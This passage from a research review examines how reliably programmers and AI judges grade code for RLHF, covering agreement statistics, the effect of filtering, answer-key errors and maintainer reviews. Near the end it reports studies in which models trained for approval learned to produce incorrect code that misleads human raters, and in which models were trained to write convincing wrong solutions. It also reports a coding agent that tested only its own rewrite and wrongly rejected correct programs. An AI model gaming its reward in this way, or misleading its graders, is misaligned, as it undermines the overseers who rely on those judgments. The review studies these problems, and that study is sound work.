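Ten Java programmers at JetBrains, which makes programming tools, appeared to agree much more. In *Assessing Consensus of Developers' Views on Code Readability* (2024), Sergeyuk, Lvova and colleagues asked them to rate 30 code snippets on five-point scales for readability and 12 related qualities. GPT-3.5 Turbo, an early ChatGPT model, wrote all the snippets, which were up to 50 lines long. The programmers' Java experience ranged from one or two years to more than ten.

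Sergeyuk and colleagues measured agreement with the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC), roughly the share of variation in the ratings that comes from differences between the snippets. The ICC was 0.78 for readability, 0.80 for nesting (how deeply blocks of code sit inside one another), 0.67 for naming and 0.53 for use of familiar patterns, but only −0.03 for the visual balance of coloured blocks on the screen. The researchers describe most of these results as moderate to good.

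Sergeyuk and colleagues attribute the agreement to shared background, since all ten programmers had worked on a common codebase. In an earlier study, the team had programmers from very different companies rate the same snippets and found little agreement. But the team calculated alpha in the earlier study, with many ratings missing, and an ICC from a complete set of ratings in the later one. They acknowledge that this change in method may account for some of the improvement.

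The choice of statistic could matter even more than they suggest. An ICC can describe the reliability of one rater or the reliability of the average of all the raters, and Sergeyuk and colleagues don't specify which they calculated. The two are related by

reliability of the average = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

where k is the number of raters and r is the reliability of one. If 0.78 describes the average of ten programmers, the figure for a single programmer is only 0.26. The same formula can be applied in the other direction to the students at King's College, since alpha is roughly comparable to a single-rater ICC. Averaging ten students with an alpha of 0.22 on correctness would give a reliability of about 0.74.

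So the contrast between 0.22 and 0.78 may largely reflect two ways of reporting similar agreement. The two groups still differ on readability alone, where the single-rater figures would be 0.26 for the JetBrains programmers and 0.05 for the students. RLHF projects usually collect one to five grades per pair, so a figure for the average of ten raters would make their data look more reliable than it is.

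### Maintainability and review comments

Maintainability, or how easily other programmers can understand and change code later, is another quality that tests barely measure. In *Early Career Developers' Perceptions of Code Understandability*, Esposito, Janes and colleagues (2023) studied 216 developers from Finnish software companies. They had one to four years of Java experience, so they were professionals but not senior experts. Each developer inspected 12 classes (self-contained units of Java code) from Apache Software Foundation open-source projects, rated how easy each class was to understand, and said whether it had a problem with its design, its style or anything else.

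Average agreement on a class ranged from 49% to 67%, compared with the 50% that coin tosses would give. Mean Fleiss's kappa, a chance-corrected measure of agreement among more than two raters, fell in the range that Esposito and colleagues call poor. Developers agreed least about a class with flawed error handling, in which 46% reported a problem. They agreed most about a class in which only 19% reported one.

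More senior people also disagree. In *CR-Bench-v2*, a benchmark for AI code reviewers, Pereira, Sinha and colleagues (2026) had two software engineers and a technical director at Nutanix label 60 comments that an AI agent had written about code changes. Each comment came with a description of a known bug, and the experts decided whether the comment pointed to that bug, made some other valid suggestion, or was noise.

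Pairs of experts chose the same label for between 48% and 75% of the comments. These figures include agreement by chance. If everyone used the three labels equally often, chance agreement would be 33%, and the kappas would range from about 0.22 to 0.63. With 60 comments, each percentage has a margin of error of more than ten percentage points.

One comment warned that a change would fail on versions of Python older than 2.7. The experts labelled it noise, but it would have been valid on a project that still supported those versions, so judging it takes knowledge of the project as well as of Python. This evidence resembles RLHF in that experts judged AI output, but they labelled comments about code instead of choosing between programs. They were also given a description of the bug in advance, which probably made the task easier. A later section on saving expert time covers this effect.

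### How filtering raises agreement

The highest agreement figure comes from the study closest to RLHF for code. Wang and colleagues report a weighted kappa of 0.897 for the 8,857 code samples in HelpSteer3-Preference, but only after filtering. They kept the three grades that agreed best out of the three to five for each sample, and dropped the sample if those three spanned more than two points. They also discarded any sample that a rater had marked as having no valid answer.

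This kind of filter can create agreement where there was none. If five raters each toss a coin to choose between programs A and B, at least three will choose the same program. If a team keeps the three grades that agree best for each pair of programs, the three grades will always be identical and kappa will be 1, even though nobody looked at the code.

The actual scale had six points, from −3 (first answer much better) to 3 (second answer much better), with no zero. Suppose five raters give −3, −3, 1, 2 and 3. The filter keeps 1, 2 and 3, which average 2, so the sample enters the dataset as a clear preference for the second answer, with no record that two raters thought the first was much better. The rule for dropping samples can't remove such a sample, because at least three of any five raters must favour the same answer, and three grades on one side never span more than two points. With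 only three raters, the filter has no extra grades to discard, so the size of the effect depends on how many samples received four or five.

NVIDIA's earlier data shows how large it can be. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) applied nearly the same filter to preferences between general answers, and *HelpSteer2* applied similar steps to helpfulness scores for individual answers.

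| Stage | Weighted kappa, helpfulness scores | Weighted kappa, preferences |
|---|---|---|
| As first collected | 0.465 | 0.489 |
| After clearer guidelines, quality checks and keeping the three closest grades | 0.706 | not reported |
| After also dropping items with a spread of more than two points | 0.791 | 0.843 |
| After also dropping near-ties | not applicable | 0.878 |

Agreement on the preferences rose from 0.489 to 0.843 without any regrading. For the helpfulness scores, the researchers added two raters when the first three differed by more than two points, so only the contested answers had extra grades that could be discarded. The vendor and the researchers eventually excluded about half of the annotations.

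In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) reanalysed the individual HelpSteer2 grades, including those left out of the published dataset. They inferred each rater's preference from the difference between the scores for the two answers, and found a weighted kappa of 0.389. Raters who stated a preference directly agreed more, with a kappa of 0.489, which fits the idea that comparing two answers side by side removes some differences in strictness. But the two figures use slightly different scales, so the gap is only suggestive.

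None of this earlier data covers code. The HelpSteer2 team removed prompts containing code because its raters lacked the expertise to judge them. We therefore can't infer from it what the 0.897 for code would have been without filtering, but it makes a value near 0.5 plausible. In the other parts of HelpSteer3-Preference, kappa after filtering was 0.896 for general prompts and 0.894 for science and mathematics, almost the same as for code. If expertise made programmers agree more or less than other raters, the filter has hidden most of the difference.

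Filtering can still be good practice. It removes careless grades, and a reward model may learn better from what remains.

HelpSteer3-Preference also shows that groups of raters can use the same scale differently. Raters from the vendor Scale AI judged the code, general and science samples, and their overall verdicts clustered around "better" for one answer or the other. The multilingual samples went to raters from another vendor, Translated, whose verdicts clustered around a tie. Wang and colleagues suggest that Scale AI may have trained its raters to give stronger judgements, or that the multilingual prompts were easier and the answers closer in quality.

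Neither explanation fits perfectly. Scale AI also supplied the raters for HelpSteer2-Preference, and their verdicts clustered around a tie. The code prompts came from the same collection of shared ChatGPT conversations as the multilingual ones, yet the code raters gave strong verdicts. Whatever the cause, a project that changed vendors between rounds could see its grades shift for reasons unrelated to its model.

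### Why the figures differ

Apart from filtering, the best-supported explanation is how much the programs vary in quality. A typical measure of reliability is the variance in quality between programs, divided by the sum of that variance and the variance of the rater's error. Gao and colleagues' formula for a noisy reward model has the same form.

Suppose a rater's error has a standard deviation of one point. If the true quality of the programs has a standard deviation of two points, reliability is 4/5, or 0.8. If the programs are more alike, with a standard deviation of half a point, reliability falls to 0.25/1.25, or 0.2, even though the rater is just as accurate.

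HelpSteer2 is close to a natural experiment on this, because the same raters scored the same answers on five criteria, each from 0 to 4.

| Criterion | Standard deviation of scores | Final weighted kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 1.27 | 0.793 |
| Helpfulness | 1.27 | 0.791 |
| Verbosity | 0.76 | 0.548 |
| Complexity | 0.70 | 0.427 |
| Coherence | 0.65 | 0.428 |

A rough calculation suggests that kappa differed between the five criteria almost entirely because the answers varied more on some than on others. Kappa was much lower for coherence, where nearly all the answers scored high (3.64 out of 4 on average), than for helpfulness. If each score is the average of three raters, the figures imply a typical rater error of roughly 0.6 points on all five criteria.

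The same effect helps explain the low alphas at King's College, where most submissions earned similar grades. It can't fully explain them, since graders there sometimes gave the same program a D and an A+.

Vague criteria also contributed to disagreement. The King's College rubric defined a D for correctness partly as a program that "functions incorrectly on some inputs/actions" and a C as one that works on the majority of them. A program that works on 90% of inputs meets both descriptions. Graders were most consistent at the bottom of the scale, where a submission might not compile or might contain no student code, and least consistent between C− and B+. At JetBrains, participants showed no agreement on only one quality, visual balance, and informal comments suggested that they hadn't understood what it meant.

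The benefit of better instructions is less clear. Agreement on coherence in HelpSteer2 rose from 0.169 to 0.387 after the team clarified points such as whether raters should consider earlier parts of the conversation. But the team was also discarding outlying grades and removing raters at that stage, so the increase can't be attributed to the clarifications alone. Messer and colleagues warn that a very specific rubric would leave less room for open-ended work. Rubrics for grading a code model have a similar problem, since most requests have many good solutions that no rubric can list in advance.

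The evidence that skill improves agreement is weak. At King's College, graders with up to a year of experience agreed with each other no better than beginners did. The most consistent group was made up of three master's students and an undergraduate, although the two groups with the most undergraduates were the least consistent. Experienced graders changed their own grades less on the repeated submission, but there were very few of them. Senior staff at Nutanix disagreed on a quarter to a half of the comments. None of these studies tested the effect of skill directly by giving novices and experts the same code.

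Only the JetBrains comparison supports the idea that shared background raises agreement, and the change of statistic makes that comparison hard to interpret. The idea is plausible, since colleagues learn the same conventions from reviewing one another's code. If it is right, a company could raise agreement by hiring raters from one team, but the reward model would then learn that team's habits, which users elsewhere might not share.

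### Taste or error

Some disagreement would remain even among careful experts with clear instructions. Zhang and colleagues found that raters had conflicting preferences on 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs, after setting aside cases where everyone saw a tie or only a slight difference. They read a sample of the conflicting pairs and looked for possible reasons for the disagreement. These included the length of the answers in 44% of cases, formatting in 32%, errors in the answers in 24%, and a prompt with more than one reasonable reading in 22%. A pair could have several causes, and they conclude that more than 75% of disagreements involved matters such as length, complexity or unclear prompts.

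These were general prompts, but programmers also differ over how many comments to write, whether to prefer a compact expression to a longer one, and what a vague request means. In Vitale and colleagues' data, some raters gave one code fragment the top readability score and others gave it the bottom score. The researchers suspect that some liked its brevity while others disliked its missing indentation and uninformative names.

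If such differences are stable, a model should be able to predict a programmer's ratings from a few examples. Vitale and colleagues tested this by showing GPT-4o, a language model, three of a person's ratings and asking it to predict the others. It did worse than an older, simpler model trained on the ratings that most people gave. The raters may have contradicted themselves, or three examples may have been too few to reveal anyone's taste. A model that gives everyone the same answer can't do well either when people disagree. At best, such predictions matched individual ratings 64% of the time in one dataset and 47% in the other, with three possible labels.

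A team with a low kappa needs to know whether its graders were careless or have different preferences. Collecting more grades per pair will average out carelessness. But if half of all programmers want comments on every function and half don't, more grades will only measure that split more precisely. The team then has to choose a style or train a model that can adapt to the user.

### What high agreement doesn't show

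Raters who all miss the same bug agree perfectly, which is why the experiments in the next section check verdicts against an answer key.

Selecting for agreement may even make such mistakes more common. The HelpSteer2 vendor removed raters who often disagreed with others, and most of them were probably careless. But a programmer who notices security flaws that colleagues overlook will also disagree with them often. In a code project, a filter based on agreement could remove that programmer too, and so discard the most valuable grades in the dataset.

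A reward model may also fail to detect when raters disagree about a pair of answers. Zhang and colleagues trained one on combined HelpSteer2 scores and found that its predicted scores for the two answers differed by an average of 1.57 points when no rater opposed the majority, and by 1.22 points when raters had conflicting preferences. Training would therefore push the policy almost as strongly towards one answer in a disputed pair as in an undisputed one.

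High agreement on a published dataset may also not carry over to later rounds of training. In HelpSteer3-Preference, two different models wrote the answers in each pair, and the 17 models used ranged from about 2 billion to hundreds of billions of parameters, so many pairs must have had an obvious winner. In RLHF, both answers often come from the current policy, so they tend to be closer in quality and to share the same faults. Programmers who agreed readily on the public pairs could disagree much more often on pairs like these, even if they are just as careful.

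## Experiments that check expert verdicts against known answers

Researchers measure how accurately programmers grade code by giving them samples whose correctness, speed or security is already known, hiding the answers, and counting the mistakes. Several of these experiments used experienced programmers and real code, so they provide direct evidence of experts' accuracy. None followed a model through training, so they are only indirect evidence about repeated rounds.

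### Choosing the better of two programs

In *Learning Code Preference via Synthetic Evolution*, Liu, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) built CodePrefBench, a set of 1,364 pairs of short Python programs. For 1,219 of the pairs, they had an answer key that didn't depend on anyone's opinion. In the 660 correctness pairs, one program was a human-written solution and the other was a model's attempt that failed a thorough set of tests. In the 352 efficiency pairs, both programs worked, and the better one executed fewer processor instructions on a demanding input. In the 207 security pairs, a static analyser (a tool that scans code for dangerous patterns without running it) had flagged one program and passed a repaired version of it.

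Eighteen developers judged the pairs. Three judged each pair, and the majority verdict counted. Two thirds of the developers had computer science degrees, nearly all had programmed for more than two years, and 43% rated themselves advanced in Python. They were generalists rather than specialists in performance or security.

The majority verdicts scored 84.9% on correctness, 74.9% on efficiency and 59.7% on security. A tie earned half a point, which is what a coin toss would earn on average. Liu and colleagues also reported how much of each score came from ties, so the other columns of this table can be calculated by subtraction.

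| Criterion | Score | Chose the better program | No preference | Chose the worse program | Right when they chose |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 84.9% | 75.5% | 18.8% | 5.7% | 93% |
| Efficiency | 74.9% | 69.6% | 10.6% | 19.8% | 78% |
| Security | 59.7% | 22.7% | 73.9% | 3.4% | 87% |

The security score is close to what guessing would produce because the developers called 73.9% of the pairs equally secure. When they did choose, they were usually right. On efficiency they seldom called a tie, and they chose the slower program in one pair in five. In training, a reward model would learn almost nothing from the security verdicts and would receive many wrong labels from the efficiency verdicts.

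A single developer would probably have done worse than the majority. If ties count as half wrong, the majority misjudged correctness 15.1% of the time, about the error rate of a majority vote among three independent raters who are each wrong 25% of the time.

But the developers' mistakes weren't always independent. One task required a count that included only lower-case letters. All three developers overlooked that condition, although every AI model that Liu and colleagues compared on the task identified it. In a security task, all three preferred code that called `os.popen`, which passes text to the system's command shell, over code that called `subprocess.run`, which here started the requested program directly. An attacker who controlled the input could have used the preferred code to run their own commands.

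The test was easier than RLHF in some ways. Every pair had a clear winner. People had written the correct programs and models had written the incorrect ones, so differences in style may have given the developers a hint. The models also hadn't been trained to win their approval. The next section describes an experiment with models that were trained to win raters' approval.

### Confidence and time

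The developers' confidence was a poor guide to their accuracy. They reported very high confidence in 31.8% of correctness verdicts, 19.2% of security verdicts and 11.3% of efficiency verdicts, and high confidence in all the rest. They were more confident about security than about efficiency, although they scored 15 points lower on security.

One likely reason is that a programmer who doesn't know about a vulnerability has no reason to feel unsure. The developers noted that they could check correctness by trying the programs out but needed specialised knowledge to judge speed and security, which fits this explanation. A team that gave more weight to confident grades would therefore have favoured the security verdicts, most of which were ties. These figures are averages for each criterion, so they don't show whether an individual's surest verdicts were more accurate than the rest.

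Haste doesn't explain the mistakes either, because the developers did worse on efficiency and security, where they spent about 9 minutes on a pair, than on correctness, where they spent 6.8 minutes. Each developer spent an average of 7.8 minutes on a pair overall, so three of them used 23.4 person-minutes.

Running the code may help graders more than extra time to read it. In *BigCodeArena*, Zhuo, Jin and colleagues (2025) cite earlier studies in which people often misjudged correctness without running the code. The team built a public site where users run two models' programs side by side before voting. In their example, two versions of a photo gallery look equally plausible as code, but only one displays properly. Most AI judges predicted users' votes better when shown the results of running the programs. But the site has no answer key, so it can't measure how much running the code improves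 people's accuracy.

### Pairs from a single model

The remaining 145 pairs in CodePrefBench have no answer key, only the developers' general preference. Liu and colleagues began with 309 tasks and had one model, DeepSeek V2, write eight solutions to each. They chose the two solutions whose text differed most and asked three developers which they would use. Removing ties and conflicting verdicts left 145 of the 309 pairs (47%).

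This part of the benchmark is the closest to RLHF because both programs in each pair came from the same model. Its results support the suspicion that such pairs are harder to agree on than pairs from different models. More than half the pairs yielded no clear preference, even though choosing the two most different solutions should have made the developers' task easier. A team that kept only pairs with a clear preference, like the 145 here, would have to grade about 2.1 pairs for each one it used.

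### AI judges since 2024

Liu and colleagues also ran AI models on the pairs with answer keys. The best scored 68.9% on correctness, well below the developers, but 81.2% on efficiency and 99.5% on security. Those models are two years old, and AI judges have improved a great deal since then.

*CodeJudgeBench* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested 26 models on 5,352 pairs of answers to programming contest problems. Each pair had one correct and one incorrect answer, and the models had to pick the correct one. The best, Gemini 2.5 Pro, was right 82% of the time on average. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, among the stronger models of 2024, was right 59% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Swapping the order of the two answers changed some models' accuracy by up to 14 points.

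The results also suggest that code becomes harder to judge as the model writing it improves. Gemini 2.5 Pro was almost perfect on an older benchmark built from GPT-4o's answers, but not on these newer pairs, in which Jiang and colleagues say the errors are often subtle. Within the new benchmark, twelve judges averaged 79% on programs by Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 62% on programs by Gemini 2.5 Pro. Part of this gap may come from how the problems were selected. A problem entered the benchmark only if a model had solved it on some attempts and failed on others, so a stronger model's pairs would tend to come from harder problems. Programmers could also find code harder to judge after successive rounds of RLHF, but no human raters took this test.

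By November 2026, models made few mistakes when judging short functions. Farrag (2026), in *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?*, had six current models, including GPT-6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5, judge Python and Java programs one at a time. When asked only for a verdict, the models accepted 1.0% of the buggy programs and rejected 3.7% of the correct ones, the latter figure after Farrag had removed programs with faulty labels. Also asking for an explanation and a fix raised false rejections to 5.9% and left false acceptances almost unchanged, at 0.8%.

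Many of these programs come from HumanEval and MBPP, two sets of short exercises that also supplied the correctness problems in CodePrefBench. Developers in CodePrefBench failed to choose the correct program in about a quarter of pairs. The comparison with the models is rough, because the developers judged pairs while the models judged single programs, and the models may have seen these well-known exercises during training. But the gap is wide enough to suggest that current models find bugs in short functions more reliably than those developers did.

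Some strong models are too strict. Farrag asked an OpenAI coding agent running GPT-6.2 Astra to judge 300 of the HumanEval programs and allowed it to run code. It accepted none of the 157 buggy programs but rejected 26 of the 143 that the answer key listed as correct. The agent ran commands in 171 reviews, but in 168 of them it tested only its own rewrite of the program, so it could confirm that its fix worked without checking whether the original was broken.

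Finding bugs is a different skill from predicting which code developers will prefer. In *Comparing Developer and LLM Biases in Code Evaluation* (2026), OpenAI's o3-mini, a reasoning model from early 2025, matched people's choices only 53 to 66% of the time, depending on the kind of coding task. There are also fewer tests with known answers for qualities other than correctness. *Themis* (2026) introduced a benchmark covering correctness, speed, memory use, readability and security in eight programming languages, and found that existing datasets covered most combinations of language and quality only thinly.

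### Maintainers reviewing whole changes

Professional programmers mostly judge changes to existing projects. The evaluation group METR studied such judgments in *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026). A PR, or pull request, is a proposed change to a project's code, and maintainers decide whether to merge it. METR recruited four active maintainers from the open-source Python projects scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest to review 296 changes by five AI models and 47 human-written changes that the projects had originally merged. Nearly all the AI-written changes had passed SWE-bench's tests.

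METR didn't reveal who had written each change, though the maintainers may have recognised some. The maintainers reviewed the changes on GitHub, as they normally would, but without the projects' automatic checks. METR told them the changes had passed tests. They accepted each one or asked for revisions, and gave a main reason for any rejection.

The maintainers accepted 68% of the original human changes. METR treated this figure as the best score an AI model could expect and divided each model's merge rate by it. If the maintainers accepted 34% of a model's changes, its adjusted rate would be 50%. After this adjustment, the maintainers would still have rejected about half of the AI changes that passed the tests. Across all tasks, including those where the AI failed the tests, adjusted merge rates averaged 24 percentage points below test scores, compared with 35 points without the adjustment.

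The adjustment assumes that maintainers reject good AI changes as often as good human ones. It also treats the 32% rejection rate for human changes as noise, but that rate isn't simply an error rate. The projects' standards may have risen since the original merge, and a different maintainer may have approved the change after a discussion that the new reviewer didn't see. On average, the maintainers rated the human changes as 90% of the way to being acceptable, so many of the rejections probably concerned finishing touches.

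Strictness also seemed to differ between projects. The adjusted gap between test scores and merge rates was 18 points for scikit-learn, 23 for Sphinx and 43 for pytest. Sphinx and pytest had one reviewer each, so it isn't clear whether pytest has higher standards or its reviewer was stricter than most.

METR also ran a rare check for rater drift. The maintainers worked in waves, and in later waves they reviewed other models' changes for the same problems. After adjusting for differences between models and problems, the chance of acceptance rose by 1.6 percentage points per wave, with a standard error of 3.7 points. METR found no evidence of a trend, but the estimate is too imprecise to rule one out. It is compatible with a fall of five points per wave, which would add up to a large change over several waves.

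The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, so the merge rates are weak evidence about current models. The 68% figure is less likely to become outdated, because it measures how experienced reviewers judged human work.

### What professional screening missed

METR used SWE-bench's tests as its answer key, and OpenAI had earlier hired professionals to check those tests. *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes how 93 experienced Python developers screened 1,699 of the benchmark's problems. The developers first had to pass a test based on 50 problems that OpenAI's engineers had carefully labelled. Three developers then rated each problem from 0 to 3 on whether its description was too vague and, separately, on whether its tests would fail valid solutions. A rating of 2 or 3 meant the problem was unfit for use.

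OpenAI kept the most severe of the three ratings, so a single objection was enough to remove a problem. This rule removes more flawed problems than a majority vote would, but also more sound ones. If each rater wrongly objected to 20% of sound problems, independently of the others, the rule would remove 49% of them (1 − 0.8³). OpenAI removed 68.3% of the problems and published 500 of the rest as SWE-bench Verified.

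Many flaws still got through. For OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), at least six engineers examined each of 138 problems that the model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. Another team rechecked every flaw the engineers reported. Of the 138 problems, 59.4%, or about 82, had serious faults. In 35.5% of the 138, the tests required a particular implementation that the description didn't mention. For example, one set of tests failed any solution that didn't contain a function named `get_annotation`. In another 18.8%, the tests covered behaviour that the description left out.

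OpenAI audited only problems that were hard for o3, so the 59.4% fault rate does not apply to the whole benchmark. But the 82 faulty problems it found mean that at least 16% of the benchmark's 500 problems are faulty, more than the 5 to 10% that the research group Epoch AI had estimated earlier.

These figures allow a rough estimate of how often the original raters missed a flaw. The raters removed about 1,160 problems. If all of those were faulty, the 82 faulty problems that survived were about 7% of the faulty total. Raters working independently would let through 7% if each missed about 40% of flaws. That miss rate would be higher if some of the removed problems were sound, and could be lower if the raters tended to overlook the same flaws. The later engineers also had an advantage, because they examined problems that a strong model kept failing.

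METR's maintainers found far fewer cases of tests failing good code than OpenAI did. They reviewed 31 AI changes that had failed the tests, covering 27 problems, and found only one valid solution. METR's sample wasn't random and came from only three projects, while OpenAI deliberately looked for faults among the hardest problems. The tests could be fair on most problems and still produce both results.

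Faulty tests also reward models for remembering details of a project. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that the company's reviewers had considered almost impossible. The tests for one problem required a setting with a specific name, which the model recalled from the project's release notes. Passing tests like these is weak evidence that a model can write good code.

### When the answer key is wrong

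Errors in an answer key make accurate raters look worse than they are. Suppose a rater is wrong on a share e of items, and a share w of the answers in the key is also wrong, independently of the rater's mistakes. Then

measured error = e(1 − w) + (1 − e)w

If 5% of the answer key is wrong, a rater with a true error rate of 15% appears to have a rate of 18.5%. A rater with a true rate of 2% appears to have a rate of 6.8%, more than three times as high. A key accurate enough to test mediocre raters may therefore be useless for comparing excellent ones.

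Farrag ran into this problem when reusing materials from an earlier study. That study's code for testing MBPP programs defined its checks but never ran them, so every program that loaded passed, including 252 buggy ones. Farrag replaced these tests with better ones, then examined the 135 supposedly correct programs that at least one model had still rejected when asked for an explanation and a fix. At least 77 had a real defect, though some failed only on extremely large numbers. For another 29, correctness depended on how an ambiguous requirement was read, and Farrag found nothing wrong with 23. Correcting the labels cut the false rejection rate for plain verdicts from 10.6% to 3.7%. The true rate could be slightly higher, because Farrag looked for defects mainly in programs that the models had rejected.

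Sometimes the instructions are wrong. In one MBPP problem, the task is to find the smallest number whose factorial is divisible by the input, and the example answer for an input of 5 is 4. But the factorial of 4 is 24, which is not divisible by 5. Two careful raters will disagree if one trusts the description and the other trusts the example.

CodePrefBench has more reliable tests for correctness, but its other answer keys are narrower than their names suggest. The security key covers only the patterns that its analyser can detect. If both programs have a flaw that the analyser doesn't look for, a developer could reasonably call them equally insecure. The efficiency key depends on the chosen input. In one pair, the program labelled faster stops as soon as it finds a repeated item in a list, but it makes unnecessary copies of the list. It is faster when a repeat comes early, and a developer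 who pictured a list without repeats could reasonably have chosen the other program.

### Mistakes and different questions

A rater can also disagree with a sound answer key because they are judging something other than what the key measures. In *Aligning Offline Metrics and Human Judgments of Value for Code Generation Models* (2022), Dibia, Fourney and colleagues asked 49 professional programmers at a large technology company to rate AI solutions to HumanEval exercises for accuracy, usefulness and the effort needed to fix them. The programmers saw each solution next to a correct one.

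In a study by Dibia and colleagues, programmers' accuracy ratings had a correlation of 0.66 with whether the code passed its tests, so they could often tell when it was wrong. Yet they rated 42% of the failing programs as at least somewhat useful. One program for counting even and odd digits failed its tests but needed only a short correction to handle negative numbers. Usefulness ratings correlated more strongly with ease of repair (0.94) than with perceived accuracy (0.87). The researchers deliberately included many programs that resembled the correct solution but failed the tests, so the 42% would probably be lower in an ordinary sample.

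The wording of a grading question affects how accurate raters appear to be. If a company asks programmers which answer they would rather use, some will choose a nearly finished program over a worse one that happens to pass an incomplete set of tests. Researchers who score the raters against those tests will count that choice as an error.

METR recorded the maintainers' reasons, which helps to separate these cases. If a maintainer rejects a change that passes the tests because it doesn't fix the problem, either the tests or the maintainer missed something. If the maintainer objects that the code is wordy or ignores the project's conventions, the tests and the maintainer can both be right. The mix of reasons differed between models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed more tests than its predecessor but also had more passing changes that maintainers said didn't work properly. Claude Opus 4 had many more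 changes that passed the tests and fell short only on code quality. The gap between test results and raters' verdicts can therefore widen because the model's weaknesses change, even if the raters' standards stay the same.

Asking for evidence can settle many of the remaining disputes. For 29 of the last 39 programs that Farrag confirmed were defective, a model that rejected the program had correctly named the defect. A team could likewise ask a programmer who rejects a passing program to supply an input on which it fails. If the program fails on a valid input, the tests need correcting, but if it gives the right result, the programmer has probably misread the code.

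## An experiment on graders before and after a model is trained for approval

Once a model has been trained with rewards for programs that people accept, its remaining mistakes may be the ones people find hard to see. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* by having the same raters judge programs a code model wrote before and after training. The raters accepted 29.6% of the incorrect programs written before training and 47.9% of those written after. This is direct evidence about people grading AI-written code, but the raters were mostly students, and the model went through one round of training that used a simple stand-in for human approval.

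### The model, the reward and the raters

Wen and colleagues first trained DeepSeek-Coder-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters, to imitate correct solutions to 2,148 problems from APPS, a collection of difficult algorithmic exercises. They then trained it with reinforcement learning on 2,165 problems. APPS has an average of 34 tests per problem, and a program counted as correct only if it passed them all.

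The team had too few human judgments of code to train a reward model. In a pilot study, raters mostly judged programs by writing simple tests, an average of 2.4 per program. The team therefore rewarded the model whenever its program passed the problem's two easiest APPS tests, meaning the two that the starting model passed most often.

Wen and colleagues then sampled 250 problems and collected human verdicts on both models' programs. They had hired 20 raters and kept 10 after a trial in which each judged 10 programs, dropping those who cheated or were very careless. The ten were experienced in Python, most studied computer science or electronic engineering, and some had entered programming contests. Raters had up to ten minutes per program and could write their own tests and run the code. The grading website blocked copying so that they couldn't paste programs into a chatbot. No rater saw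 the same problem twice or knew which model had written a program.

Raters stated how confident they were that a program was correct, from 0 to 100% in steps of 25, and anything above 50% counted as approval. A correct verdict earned $9 at full confidence and $4 at the next level down, while a wrong verdict earned $1 at full confidence and $2 at the next level down. Being unsure earned $2. A rater with an even chance of being right would earn an average of $5 by claiming certainty, $3 by claiming to be fairly sure and $2 by admitting doubt. The scheme gave raters a reason to look for the right answer, but it also rewarded overconfidence, and Wen and colleagues warn against reading the stated confidence as a probability.

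### More approval, little more correctness

After training, raters approved 14.3 percentage points more of the model's programs, although the share that were correct barely rose.

| Measure | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Verdicts that were wrong | 31.3% | 45.7% |
| Incorrect programs accepted (false positive rate) | 29.6% | 47.9% |
| Average time per program | 540 seconds | 558 seconds |

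A later check by other researchers, described below, found that the starting model solved about 35% of APPS problems. A rater who rejected every program without reading it would therefore be wrong about 35% of the time. The actual raters did slightly better than this before the model was trained for approval and clearly worse afterward.

The incorrect programs became harder to recognise after training. Wen and colleagues calculated the false positive rate only on problems that both models got wrong, so a change in the mix of problems can't explain the increase. Rater drift is also unlikely to explain it, because the same people judged both sets of programs without knowing which was which.

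The raters didn't try less hard either. On average, they spent 18 seconds longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests, with more variety. But the average times before and after training were both close to the ten-minute limit, so many raters probably ran out of time. Professionals given an hour might have caught more of the errors.

Nine of the ten raters made more mistakes on the trained model's programs. A test comparing each rater's two error rates gave a p-value of 0.049, just under the usual threshold of 0.05. The evidence for the direction of the change is stronger. If each rater had been equally likely to get better or worse, at least nine of the ten would have got worse only about 1% of the time.

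The size of the change is less certain. The sampling method implies that the false positive rate was measured on about 100 problems, so the 18.3-point increase has a margin of error of roughly 13 points either way. That margin accounts only for which problems were sampled. A second training run could have produced a model that misled raters more or less than this one did.

### What the raters overlooked

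Before training, the model's incorrect programs typically failed the first test a rater wrote. After training, some passed all of the three to five tests a rater wrote. In one example, the raters approved the trained model's program, which passed only 26.8% of the APPS tests for the problem, but found the error in the starting model's program, which passed 58.3%.

Training didn't include the raters' tests, but the model's programs could still pass them because simple tests of the same problem tend to be similar. A program that handles the easiest official cases will often handle the cases a hurried rater thinks of.

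Reading the code also became less useful. The trained model's incorrect programs had fewer helper functions (small named pieces that each do one job) and more complicated branching. Raters who couldn't follow the logic relied more on their tests, which these programs were likely to pass.

Many raters also took the shortcut of first scanning for familiar mistakes, such as a line that reads past the end of a list. In one problem about giving change at a cinema, raters rejected the starting model's program because of such a line. The trained model's program had no such line, and raters approved it after it passed five of their tests, although its method was wrong. Training removed many of the obvious mistakes that had helped raters find bad programs, but it didn't make more of the programs correct.

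### Training on correctness instead

To find out whether the reward was responsible, Wen and colleagues trained another copy of the model with a reward based on the full set of APPS tests. Raters judged its programs for 160 of the 250 problems. More of the programs were correct, and the false positive rate rose much less than it had with the two-test reward. The raters' confidence also matched their accuracy better. Since both copies had gone through reinforcement learning, this suggests that the main cause was the gap between what the two-test reward checked and what the team wanted.

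In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, however, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained models at OpenAI to solve grade-school maths problems. When they rewarded only correct answers, people with limited time found the solutions harder to check. A full test suite doesn't reward readable code either, so longer training on APPS might have had the same effect.

Kirchner and colleagues also trained a model over several rounds to write wrong solutions that a smaller model would accept. People became worse at spotting the errors over the rounds, even though the training had targeted only the smaller model. When the researchers rewarded solutions for being both correct and convincing to the smaller model, people became better at judging them. This is rare evidence about human accuracy over successive rounds, but it comes from maths, and the model was deliberately trained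 to mislead. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) uses a second model to rewrite finished solutions to make them easier to check, but leaves tests with people to future work.

### Comparison with real RLHF

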